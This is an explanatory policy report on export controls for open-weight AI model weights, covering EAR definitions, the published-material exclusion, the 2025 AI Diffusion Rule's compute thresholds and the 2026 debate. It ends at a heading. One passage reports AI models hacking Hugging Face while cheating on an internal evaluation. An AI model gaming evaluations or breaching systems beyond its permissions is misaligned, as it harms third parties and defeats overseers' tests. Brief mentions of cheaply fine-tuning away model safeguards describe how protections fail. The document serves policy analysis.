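# Export Controls on Open-Weight AI Models and the Classification of Capabilities Before They Are Demonstrated

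## How export controls work and what an open-weight release contains

An export control is a legal requirement to get government permission before sending certain items or knowledge abroad, or to foreign persons at home. Many of these controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or weapons uses, such as machine tools, pathogens, encryption software and computer chips. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern these items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The European Union, China and many other governments have their own systems.

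Governments have recently begun to ask whether AI models belong among these items. The difficult case is the open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a recent open-weight model, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced it on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the full weights for download within eleven days. Export-control law mostly exempts whatever has been made public, so weights released this way fall largely outside it. Much of the dispute over open weights is about whether they should be exempt. The rest is about timing, because regulators have to describe what they are controlling, and nobody may know what a model can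 do until well after its release.

### From item to license

BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what that person will do with it, and what else that person does. For example, a gravity meter is an instrument that geologists use to look for oil and that missile engineers can use to map the gravity field a missile flies through. The company selling it first finds its entry on the Commerce Control List, which is 6A007. Companies classify their own items and can ask BIS for a ruling, but an honest mistake does not excuse them from a license requirement. BIS controls 6A007 for reasons of national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism. The company then checks those reasons against the destination in BIS's Country Chart. An X in the cell for that destination and any of those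 reasons means that the company needs a license unless a standing exception applies.

The rules described so far depend on the item and its destination. They are list-based controls, meaning the requirement applies because the item matches a technical description on a published list. The rule is the same whether or not the seller is honest, and sellers don't have to guess anyone's intentions.

End-use control, also called catch-all control, applies because of who will use an item or what they will do with it, even if the item is on no list. Unlisted items that fall under the regulations are labeled EAR99. According to BIS's *Classify your item*, they need no license in most situations, but may need one for a restricted user, use or destination. Ordinary steel bolts, for example, may need a license if the customer is a missile factory. Whether a sale needs a license can therefore depend on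 what the seller knows, and "knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, as BIS (2009) pointed out in an advisory opinion on cloud computing. BIS can also remove the doubt by notifying a named company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license.

If the company does apply, BIS and other agencies review the use it describes, and any approval covers only that use. A change of use or user within the same foreign country counts as a new transfer, which may need its own authorization. The procedure is designed for a named recipient with a stated purpose, and a public download has neither.

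An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), the code for an entry on the list, has five characters. The first is a digit for one of ten categories, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Commerce Control List (CCL) structure* numbers from 0 (nuclear materials) to 9 (propulsion and space vehicles). Category 3 is electronics, 4 is computers, 5 is telecommunications and information security, and 6 is lasers and sensors. The second character is a letter for what BIS calls the product group: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. The last three digits identify the entry. So 6A007 is sensing equipment, 5D002 is encryption software, and 4E091, which an American rule of January 2025 created for model weights, is computer *technology*. The choice of letter matters because the law treats technology and software differently in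 one important respect.

### Export, release and deemed export

BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner," which includes carrying an item out in a suitcase or sending it by email.

Releasing or otherwise transferring technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a deemed export. BIS treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a Brazilian engineer on a work visa in Seattle reads controlled source code, the employer has exported it to Brazil.

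A foreign person's inspection of an item counts as a "release" only when it actually reveals technology or source code, so glimpsing a machine does not necessarily release the technology for building it. Oral or written exchanges of technology or source code are also releases. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), the agency's last overhaul of these terms, explains that theoretical or potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing.

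The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, presumably because running a program doesn't teach a person how it works. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* explains that object code is the machine-readable file a compiler produces from source code, the text a programmer writes. Sending object code abroad is still an export like any other.

Model weights fit this scheme badly. Like object code, they can't be read the way source code can, but no compiler produced them from a programmer's text. BIS treated them as technology when it placed its 2025 entry in group E. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on Anthropic's Fable model, also concludes that giving someone access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. The classification hardly matters when a file is sent abroad, but it matters a lot to an American laboratory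 with foreign staff. If weights were object code, the laboratory could give the file to anyone in the building without a deemed export, whereas for controlled technology it might need a license for each nationality.

### The published exclusion

These rules apply only to items "subject to the EAR," which excludes published items. Under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, unclassified technology or software is published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." BIS's examples include public libraries, open conferences and websites that anyone can visit. A manuscript, dataset or algorithm that is not yet public also qualifies if a scientist sends it to foreign journal editors, or to researchers doing fundamental research, intending it to become public if accepted.

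After BIS proposed the present definition of "published" in June 2015, one commenter observed that releasing controlled technology would itself take it outside the EAR. Another called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the definition set no minimum time for a posting to stay up. A third warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the wording in its 2016 final rule and confirmed that published items are not subject to the EAR. It also explained that copyright does not count as a restriction on further dissemination. BIS agreed that the definition did not address material posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and left that to other laws.

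There are two exceptions. Published encryption software under 5D002 stays subject to the EAR unless its source code meets further conditions. Files for making certain firearms also stay subject if someone posts them online in a form ready for a machine tool or a 3D printer. For encryption software, BIS also defines export to include making the software available for download by people abroad, unless the person posting it takes adequate precautions. American law can therefore control things that are already on the internet, but BIS has not extended this control to weights.

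In the American system, published items mostly escape both list-based and end-use controls, because the prohibitions on certain end users and end uses apply to items subject to the EAR, and published items are not. BIS reminds U.S. persons that they still may not support certain weapons programs, even with publicly available software, and the 2009 BIS opinion confirms that this restriction can reach items and services outside the rest of the regulations. In the cases that opinion dealt with, however, the person had to know that the help would directly assist a missile, chemical or biological weapons program. A developer who posts a file publicly seldom knows that about any particular downloader.

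European Union law reaches nearly the same result by a different route. The *Dual-use Regulation 2021/821* (2021) defines export to include "making available in an electronic form" software or technology to persons outside the Union's customs territory, so uploading a listed file for foreign users is itself an export. An exception for material "in the public domain," found in the notes at the head of the *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025), frees the upload. The notes on technology also exempt basic scientific research. Because the public-domain exception belongs to the notes on the list, one can argue that it lifts only the list-based control and that the end-use controls still apply. That argument is harder to make about the American exclusion, which removes the item from the regulations altogether.

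The two texts are similar because some forty states agree on their lists of dual-use items in a forum called the Wassenaar Arrangement, and each then writes the result into its own law. BIS described its definition of "published" as substantially the same as those of Wassenaar and of three other regimes, which deal with nuclear supplies, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. A government that wants to control published weights therefore has to depart from wording it shares with its allies or persuade them to change it too.

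### The parts of a release

An open-weight release is a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all of it, and Kimi K3's would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte per weight. To be usable, they need the architecture, which specifies how the weights connect and in what order the calculations run. Developers usually supply it as a short configuration file with some source code. Inference code loads the weights and runs the model. Releases normally also include a license, some documentation, and a tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model works on. Some developers add their training code, but the training data often stays private.

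The EAR treats each of these parts separately. Architecture files and inference code posted on an open website are published software, and a technical report posted there is published technology. Training code that the developer holds back is unpublished and remains subject to the EAR even if the weights are published. BIS notes in its rule on fundamental research that otherwise exempt research becomes subject to the regulations, if it is within their general reach, once its owner decides to keep it proprietary. Code that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a license, though, and most unpublished code is probably EAR99. Even the January 2025 rule targeted only the weights. *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that architecture and ancillary code did not necessarily come under the new entry.

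The weights are the part of a release whose status as "published" can be in doubt, because it depends on the license. WilmerHale expected many open-weight models to qualify, "depending on the terms of their license." A license that lets anyone copy and redistribute the file clearly qualifies, while one that gives the file only to approved researchers and forbids them to pass it on clearly does not. Other licenses allow free redistribution but prohibit certain uses, such as weapons work. These probably qualify too, since the test is about restrictions on dissemination rather than use. But a developer who makes every later recipient accept the same terms has put some condition on passing the file along, and the text of § 734.7 does not settle how restrictive such a condition can be before the weights no longer count as published.

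Two techniques can also transfer a model's abilities beyond the original file. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its weights and so its behavior. Anyone who has the weights can do this to teach the model a specialty or remove its refusals. Distillation means sending a model a very large number of questions and training another model on the answers. It requires only the ability to query the original, so closed-weight models can be distilled too.

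### One file, emailed, hosted and posted

Suppose an American company has trained a model but has not yet shown it to outsiders, and a foreign laboratory wants to use it.

If the company emails the weights to the laboratory, it has made an export. The file is unpublished, so the company goes through the same steps as the seller of the gravity meter. It may well not need a license. If no entry on the list describes the weights, they are EAR99, and the company can send them without a license unless the destination is under embargo or the laboratory or its purpose is prohibited. If an entry does describe them, the license requirement depends on that entry and the destination. Encrypting the email does not remove the requirement. BIS does not count sending a properly end-to-end encrypted file as an export, but handing over the key, knowing that it will release the contents, takes the same authorization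 as handing over the contents. The company might have a better argument for not needing a license if the laboratory were conducting fundamental research and received the file ahead of a planned public release, because of the clause on material submitted for publication. It is less clear whether a weights file is the kind of "representation of knowledge" that the clause covers.

If the company instead serves the model through a hosted interface, the laboratory sends prompts and receives answers, but the weights stay where they are. The 2009 BIS opinion treated providing computing capacity over the internet as a service outside the EAR. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to software that foreign customers use in the cloud without downloading it, concluding that the software is not exported, though technology may be. Together with the 2016 explanation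 that potential access is not a release, these opinions suggest fairly clearly that the company has not exported its model, although in June 2026 the Commerce Department demanded licenses for foreign access to two hosted Anthropic models.

If a model tells a laboratory how to build a controlled radar component, that text may itself be controlled technology, regardless of who or what wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the company running the model is then the most plausible exporter, and that a reply is not "published" because it goes to a single user. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions, and every model produced information that would likely count as controlled under the State Department's separate rules for military items. The test was a proof of concept, and nobody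 checked the answers by building anything.

If the company posts the weights for public download, under a license that lets people pass them on, the file is no longer subject to the EAR. The company does not have to classify it, check destinations or screen customers. The laboratory can download a copy, and so can a laboratory that could never have received one by email. The fewest requirements therefore apply to the form of release that reaches the most people. Commenters on the 2015 proposal objected to this result, and BIS knowingly accepted it, though for the technical information and software of the time and not for anything like a frontier model.

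### Four positions

People have taken four positions on this result. The simplest is to leave published weights alone, which requires no change to the exclusion. The second is to put weights on a control list, which requires a new entry. That entry would cover only unpublished weights unless the exclusion were also narrowed. The third is to control end uses and end users. The exclusion limits this approach too, so its supporters must either rely on restrictions on people and services or widen what counts as subject to the EAR. The most far-reaching is to require a license for publication itself, which would mean adding weights to the short list of items that can stay controlled after someone posts them, currently encryption software and gun files.

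They disagree partly about values, especially how freely people should be able to publish. But a good part of the disagreement is over questions that evidence can help answer. Does a control accomplish anything once a foreign developer offers an equivalent model for download? Did earlier controls on encryption and research achieve their goals? Can testers find out before release what a model will be able to do after strangers fine-tune it? If they can't, is the amount of computation used to train it a good enough substitute for testing?

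Several of these stem from the problem of classifying a capability before anyone has demonstrated it. The maker of a gravity meter can measure its sensitivity before the sale and compare the figure with the control list. A model's capability is whatever some user can get it to do with some tools and some effort, which may be more than anyone has yet seen it do. If a new ability comes to light, the developer can restrict access to a hosted model but cannot recall published weights, because copies are already on other people's computers.

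## The case for leaving published weights uncontrolled

American law already does not control published weights, so supporters of this position mainly have to argue against changing it. Few deny that open weights carry risks. Most argue that nobody has shown a control would do more good than harm, and some add that no control would work.

### The NTIA report and marginal risk

The US government made one of the most careful versions of the case. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that told the Commerce Department to study models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), advised the government not to restrict such weights "at this time." NTIA found too little evidence to conclude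 either that the government should restrict weights or that it never should. It wanted agencies to keep collecting evidence, set thresholds for particular risks, and act if a model crossed one.

NTIA tried to judge "marginal risk," the risk that open weights add to what people face anyway. By its definition, a risk counts only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, and greater than the risk from other technology, such as search engines and smaller AI models. It must also come from future releases, since a restriction can't take back weights that people already have. A new open model that explains how to make a poison adds no marginal risk if a search engine finds the same instructions, or if a closed model or an older open model gives them just as readily.

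NTIA applied the same test to benefits, which seems fair. But under the condition about future releases, every release raises the baseline for the next one, so a series of models could each add very little risk and still add a lot together. NTIA saw part of this problem and warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

The evidence in 2024 was fairly reassuring. NTIA wrote that no model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did, and that an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. It called the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing might be the biggest near-term worry. In a note, it described AI agents as unable to perform complex or open-ended tasks on their own.

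Much of this is now out of date. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open weights, while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. The executive order behind the NTIA report is also no longer in force, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* notes, although the January 2025 rule on model weights was consistent with NTIA's advice and exempted open models.

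NTIA's plan depends on the four-to-seven-month estimate. The agency conceded that evidence for a restriction might appear only after a dangerous model was already public, so it planned to test closed models as an early warning and act before open models caught up. It called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway." BIS took about a year to turn its 2015 proposal on published information into a final rule, which would be too slow. But BIS can move faster. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes a November 2026 rule on remote access to chips that took effect the day BIS issued it. The early warning would still fail if an open model acquired a dangerous ability first, or if nobody thought to test the closed models for it.

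### The industry letter of July 2026

The current dispute began with Kimi K3, which reportedly prompted the Trump administration to consider banning Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter in reply. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, the French developer Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Microsoft's later copy, also titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), adds OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX. EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) reports that Microsoft counted more than 270 organizations as signatories by August 3. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory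 that declined to sign.

The signatories ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models," give startups and researchers more access to computing power, and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. They also defend distillation as a normal way to improve models. In *Open letters about AI development*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this defense the letter's one surprising note. The letter mentions neither China nor export controls. It opposes prohibiting open weights, but it is unclear whether the signatories would also call a license requirement or a mandatory test "premature."

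Their security argument is that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, whereas anyone can examine an open model, find its flaws and help fix them. NTIA had made similar points in more detail. A bank or hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to another company, and academics who could never afford to train a large model can study how one fails. But NTIA also observed that many developers do their most effective cyber defense research internally. The signatories' argument also has a gap, because a developer could give known defenders access to a hosted model without releasing it to everyone. Public release is most useful to defenders whom such a program wouldn't reach, like a small town's only IT employee, and to those who can't send their data off-site.

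The economic argument is probably the best supported. Businesses can adapt an open model to their needs, use a cheap one for routine work, and avoid depending on a single supplier. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, a software company that signed the letter, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" in an expensive market. NTIA expected open weights to increase competition more in applications than at the frontier, where training a leading model still takes vast resources. The signatories recommend saving frontier models for frontier problems and using smaller ones elsewhere. If businesses do this, a control on only the most capable models would sacrifice much less of the economic benefit than a general ban. NTIA likewise thought that targeted restrictions might do less harm than broad ones.

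The letter says little about influence abroad beyond a warning about driving innovation overseas. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* gives a fuller argument. Most governments, universities and startups will never train a frontier model, so they will build on somebody else's, and whoever supplies it gains influence over technical standards and security. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, and developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The essay argues that if American developers stopped publishing weights, even more of the world would build on Chinese models. It concedes that downloads do not necessarily lead to products or revenue. China also gained this share while American developers were free to publish, so the figures don't show how much a restriction would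 increase it.

Many signatories have money at stake. In *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips. The Decoder reports that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thinks the dispute is mostly about money and market power. These financial interests make the 270 signatures weak evidence about national security, though they don't make the arguments wrong. OpenAI's and Google's support is harder to explain, since they mainly sell access to closed models. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may dislike the idea of the government deciding which models companies can offer.

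The Trump administration has so far refrained from controlling open-weight models. Its August 2026 AI framework left them out, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In November, officials were considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes this as a way to discourage reliance on those models without new restrictions.

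### Does restriction push risk out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes a more ambitious argument, that restricting open weights could make AI less safe. Most countries can't train frontier models. By one count Gomes cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Open weights give everyone else a model they can adapt and run locally. If governments cut off that supply without providing a supervised alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unofficial channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation, where auditors would see less of their AI use.

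This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Gomes points to chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia processors before the Justice Department dismantled it. This shows some people evade export controls, but to judge whether the controls failed, we would also need to know how many chips they kept out. Chips are also much harder to copy than weights. Gomes also cites the growth of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025. But American law left published weights uncontrolled throughout that time, so a ban can't have caused the growth.

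The closest evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a research firm, in which 69 percent of organizations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. These bans may have moved some use out of sight, but the figure combines suspicion with evidence and doesn't show how many employees obeyed. A proper test would measure official and unofficial use before and after an actual restriction on weights. If unofficial use rose by nearly as much as official use fell, Gomes would be right. The paper includes no such measurement.

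Gomes accepts that access limits, licensing and export controls can reduce real risks, especially from extreme capabilities, but argues that displacement may cancel the gain if there is no governed alternative. Gomes's preferred alternative is to build checks into AI chips, so that anyone could download weights but the hardware would keep a verifiable record of large training runs.

### Wrong, futile or too costly

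People may oppose controls on published weights because they think the controls are wrong in principle, can't work, or do more harm than good. These claims need different evidence, and few people in this debate hold all three.

The least common objection is that controls are wrong in principle. NTIA reports that some commenters thought the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights. The July letter contains no such argument. Its signatories value openness for its results, so they would presumably have to reconsider if those results were bad enough.

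Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* predicts that export controls on open models would be "porous and ineffective." Foreign users could steal the files or get them through intermediaries, and the controls would do little about misuse at home. Gomes likewise doubts that one country can contain files that anyone can copy, and compares weights to the encryption software of the 1990s. This argument is strong against a rule that lets a developer give weights to some people and not others, but weaker against a rule that stops publication altogether, because a file that never leaves the developer's servers is much harder to copy. Under such a rule, the main worry is that someone else will publish an equivalent model.

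In a post that Anthropic published on July 27, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese weights would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That argument does not count against an export control, which would apply to American developers who publish their own weights. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

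The letter is mainly about cost, so Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and the other signatories have all endorsed some version of that claim. Hedlin and the more recent Just Security essay make it too. NTIA's version was weaker, since it judged only that the case for restriction was unproven. A company can sign the letter and still support some rules. OpenAI, for example, told the New York Times that China's progress was a reason for a national framework, as The Decoder reports. The Just Security essay on export controls goes further and would have developers assess each model under independent oversight and release the riskiest only to vetted researchers, which in practice is closer to licensing publication than to leaving it alone.

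### When a release can't be undone

The main objection is that developers who publish weights can't take them back or stop people from removing the safeguards. Training on a few dozen examples can remove the safeguards in minutes, according to work by the UK's AI Security Institute that Gomes cites. Defenders of open weights mostly accept this. The signatories acknowledge that the developer loses control of the weights and that modified versions are difficult to trace.

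One reply is that closed models have the same weakness. Gomes describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, with ten training examples and less than 20 cents' worth of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. But a company that runs the model can screen training examples, watch for misuse and close loopholes it learns about. NTIA found that such measures do not work reliably once the weights are public.

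The signatories reply that open models also strengthen defense. That may be true in cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it quickly. Amodei doubts that it holds even there, and worries more about biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending against one takes years. The letter's examples of defense all come from software, so it does not address this concern.

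Hedlin accepts both parts of the objection but thinks an American ban would make things worse, because people would download Chinese models with possibly weaker safeguards. Hedlin proposes that the federal government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety criteria. The hope is that researchers will learn to remove dangerous abilities before release and build guardrails that users can't easily remove. If they succeed, releases will still be irreversible, but mistakes will do less harm. This is still a research program, and it can't justify publishing a dangerous model today.

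### What would change their minds

NTIA gave the clearest answer on when to restrict models. It would consider restrictions once the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits, and it included a sample table for deciding when a model makes weapons too easy to build. The table combines the education a person would need, with the model's help, and the difficulty of getting the materials. If a hobbyist or someone with a bachelor's degree could build the weapon even from heavily regulated materials, the government would restrict that class of models. If building it from the same materials would take a doctorate, the government would do nothing. In many of the cases in between, it could restrict the materials instead. NTIA meant the table as an illustration, but it specifies findings that would justify a control before any attack.

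A restriction that kept a capability out of most people's hands for a useful length of time would be evidence against the view that controls can't work. Hedlin's argument would weaken if China agreed to restrict its own releases, because an American restriction would no longer send users to Chinese models. Findings about risk alone would not persuade someone who objects to controls in principle.

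The signatories are the least specific. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms," but set no threshold, and it is unclear whether a laboratory result would count as a demonstration. If a dangerous result in tests of a closed model is enough, the government might still have months to act before an open model catches up. If only an actual attack with downloaded weights counts, it would come too late to keep those weights from anyone.

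## Listing model weights in the American rule of 2025

A control list can cover a model before any attack or laboratory result has shown what the model can do, but it must use a property that exporters can measure. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, is the fullest American attempt to define such a property for model weights. It was published on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule was about chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced models. BIS exempted published weights and never enforced the entry. The entry is still the best guide to the list-based position, because writing it forced BIS to decide how to measure a model and what to do about closed models once an equally good one is free to download.

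### Why weights, and why 10^26 operations

BIS focused on weights because they are harder to reproduce than the rest of a model. Architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse engineer, while training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. A hostile government therefore can't use the other parts without the weights, and the chip controls were meant to stop it from training its own. BIS added that safeguards are easier to remove with the weights in hand, and that a single leak may be permanent, so a terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights could keep all of the model's abilities for good.

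BIS then needed a criterion exporters could measure, so it chose training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. The entry covers models trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS thought a lower threshold would be ineffective because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. Government experts expected models at the threshold to make activities that threaten national security significantly easier. This was a prediction about the next generation of models, so BIS was classifying a capability before anyone had demonstrated it.

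For a simple network, the rule gives a formula. Each training example takes about two operations per weight to produce an output and four more to calculate how to adjust the weights, so training a model with N weights on D examples uses about 6ND operations. For language models, the examples are tokens, or fragments of words. A model with one trillion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 9 × 10^25 operations and falls outside the entry, while the same model trained on 17 trillion tokens uses 1.02 × 10^26 and falls under it. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, but collecting and cleaning the data does not. Developers budget their compute before they start training, so a company would have known before its model existed whether the entry would cover it, which it could not have learned by testing the model's capabilities.

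Under the formula alone, a company could easily have avoided the entry by training a large model, using it to write training data for a small one, and exporting the small one. BIS therefore added a rule on synthetic data. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations involve unpublished data from a single other model, the exporter must also count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model's weights are unpublished too, the exporter must add all the operations used to train it.

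The rule closes this loophole rather bluntly. Suppose a company uses 10^24 operations to train a small customer-service model, partly on answers from its own unpublished model, which took 10^26 operations to train. If the answers account for 9 percent of the training, the small model's count stays at 10^24, a hundredth of the threshold. At 11 percent, the company has to add the large model's 10^26 operations, and the small model needs a license however limited its abilities are.

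### Who would have needed a license

The license requirement applied to every destination, including Canada. BIS would have presumed approval for applications involving 18 allied destinations, among them Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and presumed denial for the rest.

Most exports to allied firms would not have needed an application. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization covered companies if they and their ultimate parents were headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies. These companies could have received weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, as long as they took specified security measures. Because the exception depended more on a company's nationality than on where it received the weights, a French company could have used it at a data center in Brazil, but a Brazilian company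 could not have used it in France.

Because BIS classified weights as technology, giving foreign staff access to them could count as a deemed export. The rule exempted deemed exports to employees of American or allied companies from the license requirement, so an American laboratory could have let a Brazilian engineer work with its weights in Seattle. The rule also did not restrict foreign customers' access to a hosted model.

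BIS built this elaborate system even though, by its own assessment, developers already held their weights closely. It expected American companies to store weights in foreign data centers to serve customers abroad, and it wanted those data centers to be secure. If BIS had enforced the entry, the main effect would probably have been to set security rules for American companies' own servers.

The entry also covered weights made abroad. American export law has several "foreign direct product" rules, which extend American jurisdiction to foreign goods made with certain American technology or equipment. BIS wrote a new one for weights, in which a data center counts as a plant and its chips as major components. If the chips were subject to the EAR and on a specified part of the list, any 4E091 weights produced there were also subject to the EAR. An Indian company that used such chips in Mumbai to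 train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have needed an American license to send the weights to Kenya. The license requirement would still have applied if the company had later fine-tuned the model on other hardware.

BIS thought this covered most of what mattered, because nobody could train a model that large without advanced chips, and many foreign developers used chips made with American technology. The argument weakens as other countries learn to make such chips without American technology.

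### Why BIS exempted open weights

The exemption partly followed existing law, and the note that grants it begins by citing § 734.7, the exclusion for published material. BIS also gave policy reasons for it. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that open weights did more good than harm "for now," citing benefits to researchers and small companies much like those in NTIA's report. Its example was foreign-language translation, where small companies had built many of the leading applications on open models.

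These reasons are hard to reconcile with the reasons for controlling closed weights. If a single leak is dangerous because nobody can undo it, publishing the weights is at least as dangerous, since it gives them to everyone at once. BIS could hold both views only because it believed the open models of the time were weaker. It indicated this by limiting its decision to the present and promising to keep watching. Taken in full, BIS's argument therefore supports controlling open weights once they become as capable as the closed models that worried BIS in 2025.

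### A floor that rises with open models

BIS didn't want to control a closed model when people could download a better one, because nobody would bother to steal it. Note 2 to the entry therefore exempts any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. The exporter calculates that number using the most efficient published training methods, and uses "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" to judge whether models match.

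Suppose the best open model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, but a developer using the most efficient published methods could match it with 1.6 × 10^26. The floor is then 1.6 × 10^26. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which needed a license before the open model came out, no longer needs one, while a closed model trained with 1.7 × 10^26 still does. If matching the best open model took only 8 × 10^25 operations, the floor would make no difference, because the entry doesn't cover anything below 10^26.

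The floor can rise but not fall. If a researcher published a technique that halved the computation needed for training, a developer could match the same open model with 8 × 10^25 operations. The note would still keep the floor at 1.6 × 10^26, so that companies with exempt models don't come to need licenses because of someone else's technique.

In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the exempt models as "less powerful" than the best open one, but the note compares training operations, and a model trained with fewer operations can be more powerful. BIS pointed out that closed developers have private methods that get more capability out of the same compute. A company using such methods might train a model far better than anything published with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and the floor would exempt it. The choice of benchmarks causes a similar problem. An open model could match a closed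 one on average and still be much worse at virology, which is the sort of difference BIS was worried about.

The floor also allowed developers outside the United States to loosen the American control, because the note does not require the open model to be American. A Chinese laboratory, for example, could have freed American companies' closed models from the control by publishing a strong model of its own. This makes sense if the control's only purpose is to restrict what is not already widely available, but it means the entry would have covered less as open models improved.

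### Closed models built on open ones

Many companies train an open model further and keep the result private. BIS wanted to let them do this without a license, but it didn't want a developer to avoid the entry by starting from an open model and then doing most of the training itself. Note 1 therefore exempts a model derived from a published one unless the extra training exceeds 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2," whichever is higher.

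BIS's introduction gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10^25, but the entry gives 2.5 × 10^25. The entry's figure is exactly a quarter of 10^26, so the introduction's figure is probably an error. It is harder to tell what the 25 percent is a percentage of. Because Note 2 is about the floor, the natural reading is 25 percent of the floor, regardless of how much compute the company's own base model took to train. On that reading, the allowance is 2.5 × 10^25 until the floor passes 10^26, and a quarter of the floor after that.

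A company that exceeds the allowance loses this exemption, but it needs a license only if the model's total, including the original training, also reaches both 10^26 and the floor. The table shows four cases in units of 10^25 operations, so the entry's threshold is 10.

| Floor | Allowance | Open base model | Extra training | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.5 | 8 | 2.4 | 10.4 | Exempt |
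| 8 | 2.5 | 8 | 3 | 11 | Controlled |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 3 | 23 | Exempt |
| 16 | 4 | 20 | 5 | 25 | Controlled |

A model given 3 × 10^25 operations of extra training is controlled if the floor is low but exempt if it is high, so better open models would have loosened this test too.

The entry also has a separate set of "technical notes," and BIS defines "operations" in the second of them. An exporter could argue that the 25 percent refers to that definition and means a quarter of the model's own total. The allowance in the last row of the table would then be 6.25 × 10^25, and the model would be exempt. BIS never had to decide whether this reading was correct.

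On either reading, the test measures how much training a company has added, regardless of its purpose. Training on a few dozen examples can strip a model's safeguards, and that would fall far below the limit.

### On the books until November 2026

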